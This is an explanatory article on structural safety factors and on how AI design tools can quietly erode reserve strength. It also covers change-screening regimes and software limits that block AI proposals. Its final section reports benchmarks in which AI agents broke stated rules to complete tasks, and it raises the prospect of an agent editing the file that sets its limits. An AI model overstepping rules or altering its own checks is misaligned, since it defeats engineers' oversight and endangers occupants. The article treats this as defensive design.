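# Human approval and hard limits for AI-proposed changes to structural safety factors

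## What a structural safety factor protects against, and where AI enters design

Engineers make buildings and bridges stronger than the expected loads require. The usual measure of this margin is the safety factor, which is the structure's calculated strength divided by the bending, compression or shear that engineers expect the loads to cause. Codes of practice set minimum values, and a licensed engineer is responsible for meeting them.

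AI systems now choose sizes for beams and columns (structural "members"), run analyses and revise designs. A revision that saves steel or concrete can also remove strength that someone meant to keep. Firms and building authorities can control such revisions with hard limits, which are rules that software outside the AI model enforces and the model cannot override. They can also require named people to approve a change before it takes effect. Neither control is much use unless the people who set it up know what the reserve strength is for.

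### From one factor to partial factors

Builders added spare strength long before anyone quantified it. The first numerical safety factors probably date from the second half of the nineteenth century (Hansson 2006, *Safe Design*). The earliest recorded use of the term is in an 1858 manual by the engineer W. J. M. Rankine, and in the 1860s the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension.

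American codes relied on a single safety factor until the 1960s. Bruce Ellingwood, who led the research behind its replacement, describes the old method in *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a short history from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The engineer calculated the stress in each member under the expected load and kept it below, say, 60% of the stress at which the steel yields, or begins to stretch permanently, which gives a safety factor of 5/3. Nobody knew how likely such a structure was to fail. The code's writers chose the factor by value judgment, based on experience, and this worked well while technology changed slowly enough for the profession to learn from its failures.

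A single factor also treats all loads alike, though engineers can predict some far better than others. Dead load, the weight of the structure and whatever is fixed to it, is usually close to the calculated value, while live load, the weight of people, furniture and goods, often differs greatly from it. Modern codes therefore use partial factors, multipliers that raise an assumed load or lower an assumed strength by an amount suited to the uncertainty in that load or strength. A design passes if the sum of the factored load effects does not exceed the factored strength.

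Take a steel beam that spans 8 m and rests on a support at each end, free to rotate there (engineers call it "simply supported"). It carries a dead load of 10 kN per metre and a live load of 15 kN per metre; one kilonewton is roughly the weight of 100 kg. The US load factors are 1.2 on dead load and 1.6 on live load, and the strength factor for a steel beam in bending is 0.9. The steel yields at 345 MPa. The plastic modulus, which expresses how much bending the shape of the cross-section can resist, is 1,000,000 mm³. The floor holds the beam straight, so it cannot buckle sideways. The check then runs as follows:

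- Factored load: 1.2 × 10 + 1.6 × 15 = 36 kN/m
- Factored bending moment at mid-span: load × span² ÷ 8 = 36 × 64 ÷ 8 = 288 kNm
- Factored strength: 0.9 × 1,000,000 mm³ × 345 MPa = 310.5 kNm
- Utilisation ratio: 288 ÷ 310.5 = 0.93

The utilisation ratio is the factored load effect divided by the factored strength. A member fails the code check if this ratio exceeds 1.0. This beam's ratio is 0.93, so it passes with 7% of its factored strength unused.

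In the older arithmetic, the loads without any factors produce a moment of 200 kNm and the beam's nominal strength is 345 kNm, so its single safety factor is about 1.73. The partial factors require only 1.6 (36 ÷ 25 ÷ 0.9). The beam exceeds that by 8% because it is a little larger than it has to be, perhaps because mills roll steel sections in fixed sizes. Cautious assumptions add more reserve, since the real floor may never carry 15 kN/m and the delivered steel is usually somewhat stronger than its nominal grade. Margin means all the reserve between expected load effect and actual strength, whether it comes from factors, cautious assumptions or oversized members, but the code check protects only the part that comes from the factors.

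The new format also kept more of the old judgment than one might expect from its mathematics. The commentary to the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) *Specification for Structural Steel Buildings* (2016) explains that the committee matched the new method to the old one for a live load three times the dead load. At that ratio, the factors 1.2, 1.6 and 0.9 combine to give 5/3 again.

### What the reserve covers

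In standard accounts of structural mechanics, as Hansson summarises them, a safety factor is meant to compensate for five things: higher loads than foreseen, worse material than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error.

Statistics can describe the variation in loads and materials, at least near the middle of the range. The rest of the list concerns mistakes in the theory or in its use, and Hansson points out that it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is wrong. Spare strength that looks pointless in a calculation can be the only protection against an error in it. A program that judges a design purely by its calculated results may therefore undervalue that strength.

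The partial factors explicitly cover part of the list. According to AISC, the strength factor allows for approximations in the theory and for variations in the properties and dimensions of members. AISC holds bolted and welded connections to a higher standard of reliability than the members they join, partly because their behaviour is harder to model and their strength depends on workmanship.

The sources seem to disagree about whether safety factors protect against human error. Hansson's list includes it. AISC's commentary warns that the standard load combinations do not account for gross error or negligence, and *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023), a review of 216 publications, states that partial factors leave human error out. The two positions are compatible because committees set the factors without counting human error,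 but the extra steel still resists an unexpected load whatever its cause.

If the beam's designer forgets a floor finish that weighs 5 kN/m, the real moment rises from 200 to 240 kNm, still well under the nominal strength of 345 kNm, and the beam stands. If the designer instead enters a span of 8 m where the building has 11 m, the moment rises to 378 kNm, which exceeds that strength, and the beam fails under its ordinary load. Ren and colleagues similarly argue that a large enough margin absorbs some errors, but that the factors do not control how often errors occur or how big they are. They cite studies that attribute 60% to 90% of structural failures to human error. That range calls for some caution because, they complain, construction investigators tend to stop once they have found a "human error" and do not ask what led to it. Even at 60%, human error would be the most common cause of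 failure, and no committee has calibrated a safety factor against it.

An AI system that assumes the wrong support condition or omits a load makes this kind of error, which safety factors are not calibrated to cover. The defence against it is checking. *Target Reliability*, guidance from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), states that its targets are conditional on quality assurance and supervision that keep gross errors out.

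### Putting a number on reliability

Partial factors state what a design must satisfy, and leave open how likely it is to fail. For that, engineers use the reliability index, written β (beta). It treats strength and load effect as quantities that vary around a mean, and it counts how many standard deviations separate the structure from failure:

β = (mean strength − mean load effect) ÷ √(variance of strength + variance of load effect)

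The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread around the mean. The following figures are illustrative and resemble those for the example beam, but are not based on test data. If the mean strength is 360 kNm and the mean load effect is 180 kNm, each with a standard deviation of 36 kNm, then β = (360 − 180) ÷ √(36² + 36²) = 180 ÷ 50.9, or about 3.5. If strength and load vary independently and follow the normal bell curve, the probability that load exceeds strength is about 2 in 10,000.

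If the strength and its standard deviation both fall by 15%, to 306 and 30.6, the index falls to 126 ÷ 47.2, or about 2.7. The failure probability rises to about 4 in 1,000, which is about 19 times higher. A change that looks modest on a drawing can greatly increase the probability of failure, because failures occur in the tails of the two curves, where they barely overlap.

The size of the increase in failure probability depends on the assumed shape of the curves. AISC uses a logarithmic version of the index, ln(mean strength ÷ mean load effect) ÷ √(V_R² + V_Q²), in which each V is a standard deviation divided by its mean. With the same illustrative figures, the cut lowers this index from 3.1 to 2.4 and makes failure roughly nine times as likely, instead of 19 times. Engineers can seldom tell from test data which version is right. Hansson notes that experiments on materials are often too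 few to distinguish between plausible distributions, which agree in the middle but differ greatly at the extremes. The index is therefore useful for comparing two versions of a design by the same method, but it doesn't reliably predict how many structures will collapse.

AISC's factors imply a target reliability index of about 2.6 for members and 4.0 for connections. *Enhanced Characterization of the Flexural Resistance of Built-Up I-Section Members*, a 2022 technical report that AISC co-sponsored, again found values close to 2.6 for beams welded from plates. The main gain over the older single safety factor was more consistent reliability. Under the old method, the index for common beams fell from about 3.1 where live load was half the dead load to 2.4 where it was four times the dead load, so buildings with heavy live loads got less protection, though no one had intended this.

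JCSS recommends a β of 4.2 for the most common design situation, within a range from 3.1 to 4.7 that depends on the consequences of failure and the cost of extra safety. This figure covers one year, and a structure has fewer chances to fail in one year than in fifty, so 4.2 can't be compared directly with 2.6. European guidance gives 3.8 over 50 years and 4.7 over one year for the same ordinary building. Anyone approving a change based on a β value needs to know the period and the formula behind it.

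### Who sets which number

In the United States, different committees set the load factors and the strength factors used in the check. According to NIST, the national load standard, now ASCE 7 from the American Society of Civil Engineers, sets the load factors for every material, and separate specifications for steel, concrete and timber set the strength factors. These standards become binding only when a public authority adopts them. The International Code Council's *Code Adoption Resources* advises an authority that wants to use a model building code to enact a law incorporating it. A legal column in STRUCTURE magazine adds that adopting a model code implicitly adopts the standards it refers to.

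European countries share a set of codes, the Eurocodes, but the European Commission's *Eurocodes national implementation* states that levels of safety are still for the member states to decide. The codes supply recommended values, and the Commission's *Nationally Determined Parameters* states that a country should depart from them only where its geography, geology, climate or chosen level of protection makes that necessary.

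Editions also change. AISC replaced its 2016 specification in 2022, as announced in STRUCTURE magazine's *AISC Releases New Version of Specification for Structural Steel Buildings*. BSI, the British standards body, is due to withdraw the first generation of Eurocodes on 30 March 2028, according to the catalogue entry for its *Eurocode* (2023). A design tool that looks up a partial factor therefore needs the country and the edition.

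Most of the numbers in the beam example never pass through a committee at all.

| Number in the beam example | Who sets it |
|---|---|
| Load factors 1.2 and 1.6 | Committee for the load standard |
| Strength factor 0.9 | Committee for the steel specification |
| Legal force of these factors | State or local authority in the US; national authority in Europe |
| Live load, 15 kN/m | The client decides the use of the floor; the code sets a minimum for that use; the client may ask for more |
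| Dead load, 10 kN/m; span and supports | The engineer, from the drawings |
| Plastic modulus, and so the utilisation of 0.93 | The engineer, or a design tool, by choosing a section |

Only the first two rows contain factors, so an engineer or a program can reduce the margin through any of the last three without editing a factor. A factor can also fall while the required strength rises. ASCE 7 used to multiply the snow load expected about once in 50 years by 1.6. STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?* traces that figure to the average behaviour of snow at eight locations. The 2022 edition maps a separate load for each site and multiplies it by 1.0. Each load is chosen to reach a target index of 3.0 for ordinary buildings, or about 3 failures per 100,000 buildings a year. In Baltimore, the ground snow load for design rose from 40 pounds per square foot (25 × 1.6) to 60. Software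 that checked only the factor would flag this change as a loss of safety.

### What AI design tools do, and why they press on reserve

Dane and Naser (2025), in *Transforming Structural Engineering*, describe AI tools used at several points in an engineer's work. Language models can make a first comparison between a reinforcement schedule and shop drawings in a few seconds. Other systems read inspection photographs for cracks and corrosion. Optimisers come closest to the safety factor. They generate thousands of possible designs, score each one and keep the best. Asterisk, a tool built by the engineering firm Thornton Tomasetti, takes in a building's geometry, wind and earthquake loading, vibration criteria and materials, and returns member sizes, material quantities and embodied carbon (the emissions from making the material). Dane and Naser report that in August 2025 only a few firms had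 such optimisers and used them only in early design, though the skills were spreading.

ASCE reported in March 2026 that firms were increasingly using AI while insisting on human oversight. One of them, Walter P Moore, tested an AI model on the US professional engineering exam and found it about 70% accurate. Dan Reynolds, who leads the firm's AI work, compared it to a graduate engineer. He did not expect better scores to make supervision easier. If a model is right 98% of the time, the remaining errors are much harder to find, and automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, makes reviewers more likely to miss them.

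Some systems now join a language model to calculation software in a loop. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Concrete Barrier Design*, built one for the concrete barriers that stop vehicles leaving a highway. A language model proposes dimensions and reinforcement. Ordinary software then calculates the barrier's resistance and compares it with the force of the design impact. The system labels the design "UNSAFE" if the resistance is below that force and "WASTEFUL" if it is more than 1.6 times that force. If the design is wasteful, another model reduces the steel or the concrete section, and the loop repeats until the resistance is between 1.4 and 1.6 times the force.

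Wang and colleagues took that band from nine existing barrier designs, whose average ratio was 1.49, and they call it a heuristic. The band has a floor as well as a ceiling, so the loop adds material to a barrier at 1.3 and removes it from one at 1.8. The loop's inputs don't include the reason for a surplus, so it trims the barrier at 1.8 even if an engineer had a reason for the extra material.

Without such a floor, an optimiser that works correctly and is told to find the lightest beam with a utilisation of no more than 1.0 will use up all the spare capacity. If it can choose any size, it will return a beam at exactly 1.0, because any beam below that could be made lighter and still pass. The example beam has a utilisation of 0.93, so the optimiser would cut its plastic modulus by 7%, to about 930,000 mm³. The lighter beam still passes the code check, but on the illustrative figures above,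 the 7% loss of strength lowers β from about 3.5 to 3.1 and makes failure about four times as likely. The 15% cut would have failed the check, with a utilisation of 1.09.

An optimiser also pushes the utilisation of every member towards 1.0 at once. In a hand design, some beams sit at 0.95 and others at 0.6 because the engineer repeated a convenient size across a floor, and the lightly used members can sometimes help when a neighbour is overloaded. A fully optimised frame has less reserve in each member than the frame it replaced, but it arguably needs more, because JCSS advises a higher level of reliability for structures with several equally important failure modes.

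To keep a reserve, someone has to write it into the optimisation problem as a constraint, such as a utilisation ceiling below 1.0 or a minimum section for certain beams. If an engineer left 8% spare capacity in a roof beam for machinery that the client might install later, but didn't record the reason anywhere, the optimiser has no such constraint and will remove the spare capacity to save steel.

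## Recognising a change that reduces the margin

A margin-reducing change is any design change that leaves less margin than the design people approved. A design can lose margin without any edit to a safety factor, so a reviewer has to compare the new design with the approved one.

A sorting procedure has to catch changes that reduce the margin whether they raise or lower the utilisation ratio. A smaller beam raises the ratio, which a reviewer can easily notice and question. A more favourable assumption about the load or the supports lowers it, so the design looks safer although nobody has added any steel.

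### Four steps

1. Fix the baseline. Store the last design that the engineer of record accepted (the licensed engineer who seals the design and answers for it). Store with it everything that produced its utilisation ratios: loads, load combinations, supports, buckling lengths, material grades, connection details, code edition and analysis method. Neither the AI system nor the design team can edit this copy.
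2. Recompute. Take the members and connections that the AI proposes and check them under the baseline's loads and assumptions. A verifier should do this: deterministic software, such as a structural analysis program with a code checker, that runs independently of the AI model.
3. Compare. Set each new utilisation ratio beside the old one. List separately every input that the AI changed.
4. Route. If no ratio has risen and no input has changed, log the revision and let it through. If a ratio has risen but stays at or below 1.0, a named person decides whether the structure can spare the reserve. If a ratio exceeds 1.0, the revision cannot proceed on the existing approval. A changed input goes to whoever is responsible for it, which for a live load usually means the client as well as the engineer.

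For the recomputation to work, the baseline should hold floor loads per square metre as well as per metre of beam. If the example beam is 5 m from its neighbour on each side, its live load of 15 kN/m comes from a floor load of 3 kN/m². If an AI then spaces the beams 6 m apart, the load on each one rises to 18 kN/m, and a check that reused the stored 15 kN/m would miss the increase.

The comparison also has to cover every member and every type of check. If the same column governs before and after the change, the highest ratio in the building can stay at 0.98 while dozens of beams go from 0.60 to 0.95, and a summary that gives only the highest ratio will not show this. Members that the AI did not change need checking too, because stiffer members take more load and a change to one beam can shift load onto the next.

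### Direct and indirect reductions

A change can reduce the margin directly, by editing a factor, or indirectly, by altering something the factors multiply or something the check does not cover. The table applies both kinds of change, one per row, to the example beam, which has a baseline utilisation of 0.93.

| Change | Example | Utilisation that the design tool would report |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: lower load factor | Live-load factor from 1.6 to 1.5 | 0.89 |
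| Direct: higher strength factor | From 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Indirect: lower live load | From 15 to 12 kN/m | 0.80 |
| Indirect: dropped load case | The case with machinery on the floor disappears | Lower, if that case governed |
| Indirect: stiffer assumed support | Ends fully fixed instead of free to rotate | 0.62 |
| Indirect: shorter buckling length | A slender column's length from 4 m to 3 m | Beam unchanged; the column's calculated buckling load rises by 78% |
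| Indirect: higher material grade | Yield stress from 345 to 450 MPa | 0.71 |
| Indirect: altered connection | Four bolts instead of six | 0.93, unchanged; the bolts lose a third of their strength |
| Indirect: different analysis method | A computer model in which the floor slab shares the load | Unknown until both designs go through the same method |

None of the edits in the table raises the beam's reported utilisation, so an alarm triggered only by a rise would miss them all. The largest fall comes from modelling the ends as fixed, which cuts the calculated bending moment from 288 to 192 kNm. If the real connections let the ends rotate, the beam still has to carry 288 kNm.

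Some of these edits may be correct, since the fabricator may in fact supply the stronger steel and the connections may hold the ends rigid. The procedure still flags them because someone has to confirm the fact before a lighter beam depends on it. Changes to connections deserve particular suspicion because the member check does not detect them. A change of this kind preceded the 1981 Hyatt Regency walkway collapse in Kansas City.

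A new analysis method needs a slightly different comparison. According to *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in July 2026, the agency's staff accepted in 1997 that new methods would predict a plant's behaviour more accurately, but considered it invalid to compare the results of two different methods. The analyst had to use the same valid method for the situation before and after the change.

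Suppose the old method gives the baseline beam a utilisation of 0.93, while a new method gives 0.80 for the same beam and 0.92 for the AI's lighter one. By the new method, the lighter beam raises utilisation from 0.80 to 0.92 and so reduces the margin. Comparing the old 0.93 with the new 0.92 would make the design seem slightly improved. The better method may justify the loss of margin, but someone should make that decision knowing about the loss.

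A lower factor does not always reduce the margin, as with the US snow load. The verifier should therefore multiply the factor by the load and compare the results before and after the change, and should treat a new code edition as a change to the baseline.

### The altered beam

Now let the AI make two changes to the example beam at once. It lowers the live load from 15 to 12 kN/m, perhaps because it has replaced the client's figure with the code minimum, and it reduces the plastic modulus from 1,000,000 to 850,000 mm³. The factors stay at 1.2, 1.6 and 0.9. On the AI's own assumptions the check runs:

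- Factored load: 1.2 × 10 + 1.6 × 12 = 31.2 kN/m
- Factored bending moment: 31.2 × 64 ÷ 8 = 249.6 kNm
- Factored strength: 0.9 × 850,000 mm³ × 345 MPa = 263.9 kNm
- Utilisation ratio: 249.6 ÷ 263.9 = 0.95

The beam passes with a utilisation of 0.95, which looks much like the 0.93 that the engineer approved. But under the original load the factored moment is still 288 kNm, so the utilisation is 288 ÷ 263.9 = 1.09 and the beam fails.

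The lower live load was the main reason the reduction in margin was hard to see. By itself it would have brought the utilisation down to 0.80, but the smaller section used up the capacity this freed. A reviewer who looks only at the finished design finds a beam with 5% of its strength to spare and no sign that the load used to be higher. If the floor does get the original load, the beam's 15% loss of strength makes failure about 19 times as likely, on the illustrative figures used earlier.

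The client may have decided that the floor will carry less, in which case 12 kN/m is the right load and the smaller beam meets the code. The recomputation shows only that the design now depends on the lower figure, so whether that figure is right is referred to people who can answer.

### Small reductions that add up

An AI system in a design loop rarely makes one large cut. Suppose it reaches the same beam in three rounds, each cutting the live load by 1 kN/m and the plastic modulus by 50,000 mm³, and someone accepts each round before the next begins.

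| Round | Live load (kN/m) | Plastic modulus (mm³) | Utilisation, AI's own load | Utilisation, previous round's load | Utilisation, original load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15 | 1,000,000 | 0.93 | – | 0.93 |
| 1 | 14 | 950,000 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 13 | 900,000 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 12 | 850,000 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.09 |

Even a reviewer who distrusts the AI's load and checks each round's beam under the previous round's load will pass all three rounds. Each accepted version becomes the standard for the next, so the standard shifts with the design. Only the last column shows that the beam stopped meeting the original requirement in round 2.

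For every revision, the verifier should report both the change since the last accepted version, so the approver can see what is new, and the total change since the original baseline. A project may need a new baseline when the client changes the use of a floor or the design code changes. The person who issues the new baseline should first accept the total loss of margin to date, and the old baseline should stay on file.

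### How US nuclear plants screen changes

An American nuclear plant's licence rests on a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the analyses that show it to be safe. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, lets the operator change the plant without the NRC's prior approval if the change passes certain tests. The wording current as of 9 July 2026 is in *Changes, tests, and experiments* on eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The industry's draft guidance, NEI (2000) from the Nuclear Energy Institute, divides the review of a change into applicability, screening and evaluation.

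The operator first checks whether another regulation sets more specific criteria for this type of change. If one does, that regulation governs. Otherwise, the operator screens the proposal, which counts as a change if it affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. A proposal that affects none of these needs no further evaluation.

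For a change that survives screening, the operator must obtain a licence amendment in advance if it alters the technical specifications in the licence, or if it would do any one of eight things:

1. increase the frequency of an accident that the report already evaluates, by more than a minimal amount;
2. increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions, by more than a minimal amount;
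3. increase the consequences of such an accident, by more than a minimal amount;
4. increase the consequences of such a malfunction, by more than a minimal amount;
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material;
8. depart from a method of evaluation that the report describes.

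If none applies, the operator may go ahead, but must write down why. It sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months and keeps its records of changes to the plant until the licence ends.

The eighth criterion is the most relevant to AI design tools because it treats a new calculation as a change in its own right. The operator may alter an element of an approved method if the results are conservative or essentially the same. It may switch to another method only if the NRC has approved that method for the purpose. The NRC explained in the Federal Register (1999), the government's official journal, why the rule covers more than hardware. Otherwise, an operator could revise an analysis, update the report, and then alter the plant without approval because the alteration satisfies the revised analysis. The same gap exists in the example of the altered beam, where the live load is revised instead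 of the analysis.

The NRC also worried that if operators evaluated several changes together, an improvement in one place could offset a loss in another and make the package seem harmless. An AI that submits 40 revisions in one batch creates the same problem if the software reports only their net effect.

The nuclear rule is less useful for limiting cumulative loss. The operator compares each change with the safety report "as updated", which the rule treats as including the operator's own earlier changes. The baseline therefore moves, and none of the eight criteria limits the sum of many minimal increases.

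The NRC's proposal of July 2026 would partly fill this gap by letting operators use calculated risk to show that an increase under the first two criteria is minimal. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's expert advisers, set out the limits in its letter of 24 July, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). Each change would have to add less than 5 in 10 million to the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core, and the plant's total would have to stay below 1 in 10,000. A plant that starts at half that total could make about 100 changes just under the single-change limit before reaching the limit on the total. Similar limits, each ten times lower, would apply to a large early release of radioactivity.

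The operator would also have to show that it had maintained safety margins, and the committee found that the draft guidance on this lacked detail. The guidance requires "documentation and justification" of how the operator maintains the margins but gives few criteria for judging the answer. The committee supported the proposal overall but recommended that the NRC audit the first changes that operators approve for themselves. A structural firm that writes only "margins must remain adequate" into its procedure will also lack criteria for judging a change.

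The proposal would also loosen control over methods. An operator could adopt some new methods without prior approval if the NRC had approved its programme for testing how far such models can be trusted. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the NRC's chairman expected the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a different rule, on data from demonstration reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* described it as the first major reactor rule change completed under the same presidential order, so the eight criteria were still in force at that point.

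### How England screens changes to higher-risk buildings

English law applies a stricter and simpler test to tall residential buildings. The regime covers buildings at least 18 m or seven storeys high with two or more homes, according to Thomson Snell & Passmore's *Building Safety Act 2022* (2026). The client needs approval from the Building Safety Regulator before work starts. *The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023* (version current on 15 May 2026) sort any later change to the approved plans and documents into three classes.

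| Class | Examples | What must happen before the work |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Structural design or structural loading; number of storeys; external walls; design assumptions in the compliance statement | The regulator grants an application, normally within six weeks |
| Notifiable | Layout of a flat; number or size of openings for pipes and cables | The client notifies the regulator |
| Recordable | Any other change to the approved plans or documents, such as a product that meets the same design specification | The contractor records it |

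The contractor enters every change in a change control log, with the reason for it, its class, the people who gave advice, the documents it affects and how the building will still comply. The client then has the affected documents revised. The class determines whether work can begin at once, after notice, or only after the regulator's decision. The regulator can also move a type of change into a higher class for a particular project.

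Both of the AI's edits to the example beam would be major changes, because the lower live load alters the structural loading and the smaller section alters the structural design. If the compliance statement records the live load as a design assumption, changing it is a major change for that reason too. Classifying the edits this way requires no calculation and doesn't depend on the safety factors.

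The rules also allow related changes to go into one application, but not unrelated ones, so a client can't use a strengthened roof to get a weakened floor approved. If a further notifiable or major change follows from a pending application, the client has to wait for the decision on that application before applying for the further change.

This baseline also moves, because once the regulator grants a major change, the revised document becomes the agreed one for later changes. The drift is less dangerous than under the nuclear rule because the regulator decides on every structural change. But the listed contents of the log do not include a running total of lost margin, and a regulator who receives three applications in two years may judge each against the one before. A firm that uses an AI design tool should supply the total.

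The English test covers any change to the structural design, whether it improves the structure or weakens it, so a heavier beam goes through the same process as a lighter one. The nuclear rule applies mostly to changes for the worse, but it requires more analysis and more judgment by the party that wants the change.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Screening can fail even where the law requires extensive safety analysis. The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS originally activated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the reported limit to 2.5 degrees. The redesign also removed a second condition for activation, so a false reading from one sensor could activate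 MCAS.

Boeing had assessed the danger of an unintended activation before the redesign but did not carry out a full new assessment afterwards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told the press in 2019 that the change had not triggered one because it did not affect the most critical phase of flight, which the agency took to be high-speed cruise. This is the same mistake as reporting only the highest utilisation ratio in a building, because the worst case had not changed but a previously harmless case had become dangerous.

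Some of the people who might have objected to the larger limit did not know about it. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew, but key certification engineers did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found in 2019 that Boeing's certification documents had not evaluated MCAS as a complete function. Separate groups had each received only fragments of information about MCAS, which made its importance hard to recognise.

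Boeing's original assessment also used incomplete simulator tests. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the tests had reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the sensor failure that could cause it, nor the several cockpit alerts that would come with such a failure. MCAS could also activate again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it, so the movements could add up. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

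Poor screening was one of several causes. Investigators also criticised Boeing's assumptions about how fast pilots would react, what it told the airlines, and the FAA's oversight. But the four steps would have caught this change early. The original function was limited to 0.6 degrees at high speed. Comparing the redesign with that baseline would have shown a larger limit, a wider range of speeds and one fewer condition for activation. Any of these differences should have sent the redesign to the engineers who had accepted the first version.

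### Too many alerts or too few

A sorting rule can miss a change that reduces the margin, so the reduction goes through without anyone agreeing to it. It can also send approvers so many harmless changes that they have little time for the serious ones and eventually miss errors because of approval fatigue.

England has some experience of the second problem. Owners who alter an existing higher-risk building must apply to the regulator under Category A, which requires full documentation, or the lighter Category B. *Works To Existing HRBs* (Coxon, 2026) reports that the regulator received about five times as many Category A applications as expected, many of them for relatively minor works, and that residents and the regulator bore the delay and expense. These applications concern new projects in existing buildings, so the figure does not measure the three-class system for changes, but it does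 show that a broad category can cover far more cases than expected.

Mondaq's *Government moves to make higher-risk building safety requirements more proportionate* reports that ministers are inclined to move most work inside individual flats to Category B, though they have not made a final decision. The consultation proposed keeping work that affects load-bearing walls in Category A. The lighter requirements would thus apply to work that has little effect on the structure, which seems appropriate.

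The nuclear industry has had the same argument. In 2000, NEI argued that evaluating and reporting a change with no effect on any design function wasted effort, because such a change could never meet the criteria for prior approval. The NRC had already accepted much of this in 1999, when it wrote screening into its definition of a change. But it warned that a safety report may describe a pump without mentioning its bearings, yet new bearings can affect how the pump performs, in which case the operator must evaluate them. Lack of effect is the reason to leave a change out, and a list of minor components is a poor guide to which changes have no effect.

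AI design tools increase the number of changes to review, but they also make the changes easier to sort. Suppose a tool proposes 400 revisions in a week and 20 of them reduce the margin. At ten minutes each, a rule that sends every structural change to a person takes 67 hours, more than one reviewer's working week. An automated verifier can recompute all 400 and pass on only the 20, which leaves the reviewer more than three hours for each in the same total time. This only works if the verifier's baseline is complete. A load case missing from the baseline will be missing from every comparison, so the time saved should go first into checking the baseline.

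A missed reduction is also the more serious error, because it can remain in the building for its whole life, whereas a false alarm only takes up some of an engineer's time. That favours a low threshold, with a small tolerance so that rounding doesn't set off alerts. A firm might let the software pass any rise in utilisation of up to 0.01, provided it measures the rise from the original baseline. If it allowed another 0.01 in each round, ten rounds could take the example beam from 0.93 to 1.03 without an alert.

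## Limits that software enforces on the AI system

### Why an instruction is not a limit

An engineer could try to protect the example beam by writing "do not lower the live load" in the AI's prompt, the text that gives a language model its instructions. The model will usually comply. But the model also chooses which commands to send to the design software, and ordinary design software carries out any valid command. If the model sends a command to lower the live load despite the instruction, the software will lower it.

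Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, measured how often models break a rule they have read. They gave office tasks to 12 openly downloadable models working as agents, which means that each model ran software tools in a loop without supervision. In each of 97 scenarios, the agent could finish only by breaking a rule, for example by releasing a payment that lacked a required approval. When the rule was in an internal document, the agents broke it in 32.2% of runs, and in 43.6% when the researchers pressed them to keep going until the task was complete. When the user stated the same rule in the task itself, they broke it in 4.7% of runs, and in 8.5% under pressure. Ignorance of the rule was rarely the cause, since under pressure 98.3% of the violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared in front of the agent, and in 89% of a sample the agent had written the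 rule down first.

Under pressure in these scenarios, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. The test did not include the strongest closed models. The scenarios are deliberately harsh, but a design brief can easily create the same conflict. An AI told to take 10% of the steel out of a frame that has only 6% to spare can reach its target only by changing something it should leave alone. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) tied agents' performance to numerical targets in 40 scenarios. Violation rates across 12 models ranged from 0% to 62.8%, and most models were at or above 25%.

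*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) reports experiments in which agents could violate their constraints even when they received them at every step. The violation rate fell when a separate monitor intervened. Better models will break fewer rules, but at GLM 5.3's violation rate of 1%, a firm that faces such a conflict 400 times a year would still have about four violations.

### Propose, verify, block

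The alternative is to take the decision away from the model. The AI can submit a proposal but has no permission to change the design. The verifier recomputes the proposal from the stored baseline, and a short program compares the results with fixed rules, then blocks the proposal, passes it or refers it to a person.

```
review(proposal):
    if any required evidence is missing:              return BLOCK

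    run verifier on: proposed members,
                     stored loads, factors and supports
    if the verifier did not finish:                   return BLOCK
    if any utilisation > 1.00:                        return BLOCK
    if any utilisation > its original + 0.05:         return BLOCK

    if the AI changed no input
       and every utilisation <= its original + 0.01:  return PASS

    return REFER to a named person
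```

"Original" means the utilisation in the baseline that the engineer of record first accepted. The thresholds of 0.05 and 0.01 are examples, and the firm's responsible engineers would have to choose their own.

The rules follow the order of the "Approval Gate" pattern described by Huang and Zhou (2026) in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*. The software checks for prohibited actions first, then automatically approves actions on a list of harmless ones, and sends everything else to a person. This last default matters most because it covers cases that nobody foresaw. For example, if the AI adds a column that was not in the baseline, that column has no original utilisation to compare, so the proposal cannot pass automatically.

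These limits work only if the AI cannot edit them. The verifier, the baseline and the review program should be kept under an account that the AI cannot write to, and only the review program should be able to release a revision to the live design. Otherwise, an agent that cannot get a beam to meet the limit of 1.00 might edit the file that sets the limit. Huang and Zhou recommend nesting such restrictions, including those on an agent's file access, network access and budget, so that a failure in one layer does limited damage.

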